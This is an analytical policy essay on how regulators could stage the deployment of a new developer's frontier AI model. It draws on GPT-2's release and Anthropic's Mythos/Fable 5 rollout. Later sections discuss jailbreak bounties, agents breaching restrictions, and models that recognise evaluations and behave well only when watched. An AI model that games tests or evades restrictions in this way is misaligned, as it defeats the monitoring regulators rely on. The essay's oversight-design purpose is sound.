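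The table also shows how being unknown slows a developer down. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence at every stage, and a company wants to increase its total use a thousandfold. If the regulator starts out 90 per cent sure of the model, each stage can quadruple the total, and the company needs five stages. At 82 per cent, each stage can double it, and the company needs ten. At 50 per cent, each stage can add only a fifth, and the company needs 38. An entrant therefore has a strong reason to arrive with good evidence, and a regulator can let it expand faster in return without lowering the standard.

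One of their examples shows how quickly growth uses up confidence. Five self-driving vehicles work in a mine for two years, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience. The regulator's initial confidence justifies five times as much again, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses it up in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps that margin above 15 months.

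### What the method assumes

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds only if the system and its use stay the same and the early use resembles the later use. Safe driving in summer, for example, does not show that a car will be safe in winter. A single accident destroys the confidence completely, and they had not yet worked out how it should recover.

The regulator's initial level of confidence is the weakest part of the argument. They think a regulator could reasonably be confident that a simple safety monitor in a mine has no dangerous fault, but could not be as confident about a car that relies on machine learning on public roads. For the car, they suggest a weaker claim, that its accident rate is probably below some very low limit. This claim can support deployment only for a short time. A regulator who is 80 per cent sure of it could let one test car drive for a month,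 then three cars, then nine. After about a hundred vehicle-months, the small risk that the limit allows would start to matter.

Experts have also been badly wrong about such numbers. The first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket had passed expensive checks but was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of failed assessments.

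A frontier model is harder to vouch for than a car. Nobody can be 82 per cent sure that a model has no faults, because determined users can probably get past any model's restrictions. A regulator can still use the method as a guide if it defines the accident narrowly, for instance as a model giving decisive help in a real attack, and treats the percentages as rough judgements. The method's most useful lesson for AI is that the next stage should be a small multiple of all the use so far.

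### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued text fairly convincingly. The company worried that people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes staged release as leaving time between releases to study the risks and benefits as the models got bigger. OpenAI published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

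Four outside research groups studied the GPT-2 models between the later release stages. In Cornell's study, people rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. Another group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat.

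In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the model it had already released might change its plan. It gave no figure for either, so an outsider could not have known what result would have stopped the final release.

GPT-2's staged release also differed from a drug trial, which gives the same drug to more patients at each stage. Each stage released a stronger model than the last, and anyone could download it the day it came out. A summer without incident after the medium model's release was therefore weak evidence about the full model.

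Others replicated GPT-2 during the delay, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced plans to publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers concluded that the copies had made the delay pointless, while others praised the company for starting a discussion about norms. Both views seem right. The delay prevented little harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be capable of little, but it was low-stakes practice for releasing more dangerous models.

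### Mythos, from fifty partners to the public

The most informative recent case involves an established developer, Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to roughly 50 organisations that defend or maintain important software.

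The partners used the model to search their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. Each had to meet security requirements first, and Anthropic chose organisations whose software an attacker could use to do enormous damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

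A week later the company launched two versions of a new model of the same class. Claude Mythos 5 went to the existing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version arrived less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

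Anthropic made this last expansion because it judged that its safeguards were ready. It reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards by finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards in general, and had not found one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first attempt. The testing was serious, but on June 2 the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access, and on June 9 it announced that it had them. It may simply have finished work that had been going on for weeks, but nobody outside could check because no pass mark had been published beforehand.

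The two months with partners also tested different conditions from those of the public release. Security teams at banks and utilities have little wish to attack anybody, and their model lacked the safeguards that the public version depended on. Their experience showed how strong the model was, but only the attempts to break the safeguards gave any evidence of how criminals would fare with the public version.

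### A step back that hit everyone

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model because it had heard of a way around Fable's restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Anthropic objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the trick had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government then restored access in steps. It first let a select group of organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and lifted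 the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

Whoever was right about the danger, neither side had prepared for scaling back deployment. The government had not said in advance what would justify it, and the company could not withdraw access from some users while keeping it for others. A new developer would be in a worse position, because 18 days without its only product could ruin it.

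### A sequence for an entrant

Both cases suggest that a regulator and an entrant should agree on the whole sequence of stages before the first one begins, including how the entrant would be moved back to an earlier stage. The table outlines such a sequence for a company whose first model can work as an agent. The caps are in agent-hours, so one agent working for a day uses 24.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Cap on total use | Needed to move up |
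|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal | The company's own staff, on isolated computers | 10,000 agent-hours, with at most 50 agents at once | Outside testers have finished; staff have caught planted breaches |
| 2. Vetted | About 50 organisations with good security | 160,000 agent-hours | Reports match customers' own records; the breach rate is below the agreed limit |
| 3. Limited public | Customers who have proved their identity; no help with hacking or dangerous biology | 10 million agent-hours | The company has shown that it can cut off one group or one kind of task within an hour |
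| 4. General | Anyone, through the company's servers | None | Ordinary supervision |

Before stage 1, the company would have to pass tests such as an attempted break-in by the regulator's team and a rehearsal of a false alarm. These tests, together with evidence about the model from its training, would provide the initial confidence that Bishop and colleagues' method requires. A company that did badly could still enter, but would have to grow more slowly.

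The caps allow total use to double about ten times between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 3. Within each stage, the company would double its total, then pause for the regulator to review the results before doubling again. If every doubling took two weeks, the company would need about 20 weeks after stage 1. The figures are guesses, and a regulator should adjust them to how dangerous the model is.

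Completing ten million agent-hours without a serious incident would be an achievement, but it would provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The hypothetical established developer's agents caused ten serious incidents in 100 million hours. An entrant with the same rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing all three capped stages without one. At three times that rate, its chance would fall to 5 per cent. The stages would therefore usually expose an entrant that was much worse than the established developer, but would often fail to detect one with the same incident rate.

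The regulator should therefore base most promotions on breaches, in which an agent gets past a restriction without causing serious harm, because these happen more often. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock use for car crashes, it takes about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20 per cent. If agents breach a restriction once in 1,000 hours, stage 2 would produce around 160 breaches, which is more than enough. If the breach rate rose as new customers arrived, the regulator would have reason to delay promotion, even if nobody had been hurt.

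### Testing whether the company tells the truth

These counts are worthless if the company hides breaches or fails to notice them, and a new firm has no history of honest reporting. A regulator can gather evidence about reporting much faster than evidence about accidents, because it can arrange test breaches. Some of the vetted customers could agree to make an agent break a rule on a set day and tell only the regulator. The regulator would then check whether the company reported the breach, and how soon.

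If the company reports all of 30 planted breaches, it is probably missing fewer than one in ten breaches. This result is modest, but the company can achieve it in a few weeks. It would also remain useful when the model changes, because the test measures the staff and their monitoring more than the software. The company might guess which breaches are fake, so the regulator should make the planted breaches resemble real ones and vary the customers who take part.

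### When the company moves back

The written agreement should specify what sends a company down a stage. A serious incident would return it to the previous stage until it had found the cause and outside testers had checked the fix. A company that hid an incident should go back to stage 1 and start counting again, because all its earlier reports would be in doubt.

Moving a company back to an earlier stage has to be a routine measure that the company can survive. If the only choice is between doing nothing and shutting the company down, officials will hesitate when the evidence is unclear, and staff will be afraid to report problems. A company that can return to 50 vetted customers keeps some income and can keep learning. Customers would need a warning in their contracts that access may shrink, so that a hospital, for example, does not build its appointments system on a model in stage 3.

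An entrant that keeps records of use could also find out who had used a newly discovered trick and cut off only those accounts, instead of restricting everyone. Anthropic requires businesses that use its strongest models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so it can study new attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that this remains the default for the newest model in the series, which the company still offers only to vetted organisations. Customers with confidential data dislike the policy, and a new company with weak security would be a bad place to store that data, so the break-in test has to come first.

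### A new model partly resets the record

Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and the usual statistical methods discard a system's past record after any change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out when the old record can still count. The most favourable case is a change that should make the system safer however safe it was before, such as adding an independent monitor that can only stop dangerous actions. Let *φ* be the probability that the change did no harm. Before the new version has run, even an endless clean record for the old version guarantees a confidence of only *φ* that the new one is safe enough.

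For a new filter on the same model, *φ* may be 95 per cent, so the company could stay at its current stage. But nobody knows how to estimate *φ* for a new model that can do things its predecessor could not, so that model should start again at stage 1, though it might pass through faster.

With a vaguer belief that new versions are usually better, more safe operation of the old version will, past a certain point, lower the confidence that the method can guarantee in the new one, because the safer the old version proves to have been, the easier it is for the new one to be worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions later work on using earlier operation when data on the changed vehicle are scarce, so the problem remains open.

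Some trust in the company should carry over too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose last *n* products all met a safety requirement. If an observer knew nothing about the developer's methods beforehand, the chance that the next product will also meet it is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula gives 50 per cent for a company with no products, 80 per cent after three and 92 per cent after ten, so an entrant can close much of the gap within three models. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too optimistic because it assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, where developers are trying to make each new model different from the earlier ones.

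### Models and criminals that wait

All these calculations assume that the chance of an accident is the same in a small stage as in a large one. A model that recognised a test and behaved better during it would break that assumption, and 30,000 days without an accident would prove nothing about the next day. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 showed elevated signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that Anthropic conceded this made its assessment less reliable.

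Staged deployment is somewhat less vulnerable than a laboratory test to a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, because vetted customers give the model real work. Inspectors can also compare how often agents break rules in obvious tests and in ordinary use, and a large gap would be a warning. But a model might learn from the news or its instructions that it was in a trial stage. If a model could plan to behave well until the trial ended, stages without incidents would deserve much less weight than the monitoring that would catch misbehavior later.

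A criminal who finds a way past a model's restrictions while it has 50 customers gains more by keeping quiet until the model has millions. Paying people for the workarounds they find, as Anthropic did, gives some of them a reason to report them early. A regulator could require an entrant to do the same in stages 2 and 3, with rewards large enough to compete with what a criminal would pay.

### Before the first customer and after the last stage

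Because of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, Stage 1 counts the company's own use and limits how many agents can run at once. OpenAI's 1,200 agents could have used up 10,000 agent-hours in less than nine hours. The agents were also exchanging messages, so those hours would have been closer to one trial than to thousands of independent ones.

Stage 1 is also the hardest to supervise. The company has no customers who could complain or whose records could be compared with its own, and its staff have a reason to let the model help with their research as soon as it works. The regulator would have to rely on logs that the company cannot easily alter, perhaps with copies held by the cloud provider, and on an inspector who can visit without notice.

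Publishing the weights should not be a fifth stage, because a company can scale back every earlier stage if something goes wrong but cannot recall downloaded weights. A clean record with the model's restrictions in place is also weak evidence that copies without them would be safe. An entrant that wants to publish its weights could run the model on its own servers through stage 3 to find ordinary faults. It should then show that the model would be safe enough even after skilled people had spent weeks trying to bring out its worst behaviour.

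### Rivals do not wait

Twenty weeks is a long time in this industry: in June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. For a start-up that spends $100 million a month, the wait would cost about $460 million, less whatever its early customers paid. A company under that pressure may cut corners within each stage or move to a country that doesn't require staged deployment.

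The public gains from such a delay mainly when the model is ahead of all others. Project Glasswing gave defenders a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. An entrant that is catching up cannot give defenders that head start, because attackers can already use the established developers' models. It adds another set of safeguards that may be weaker than the rest, and another company whose agents may escape.

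A regulator could therefore shorten stage 3 for an entrant whose model is no more capable than those already on sale, if its safeguards had survived the same attacks as theirs. The internal stage should keep its full length, because it takes little more than a week with 50 agents and is the only stage that tests how the company handles its own agents before anyone else depends on them.
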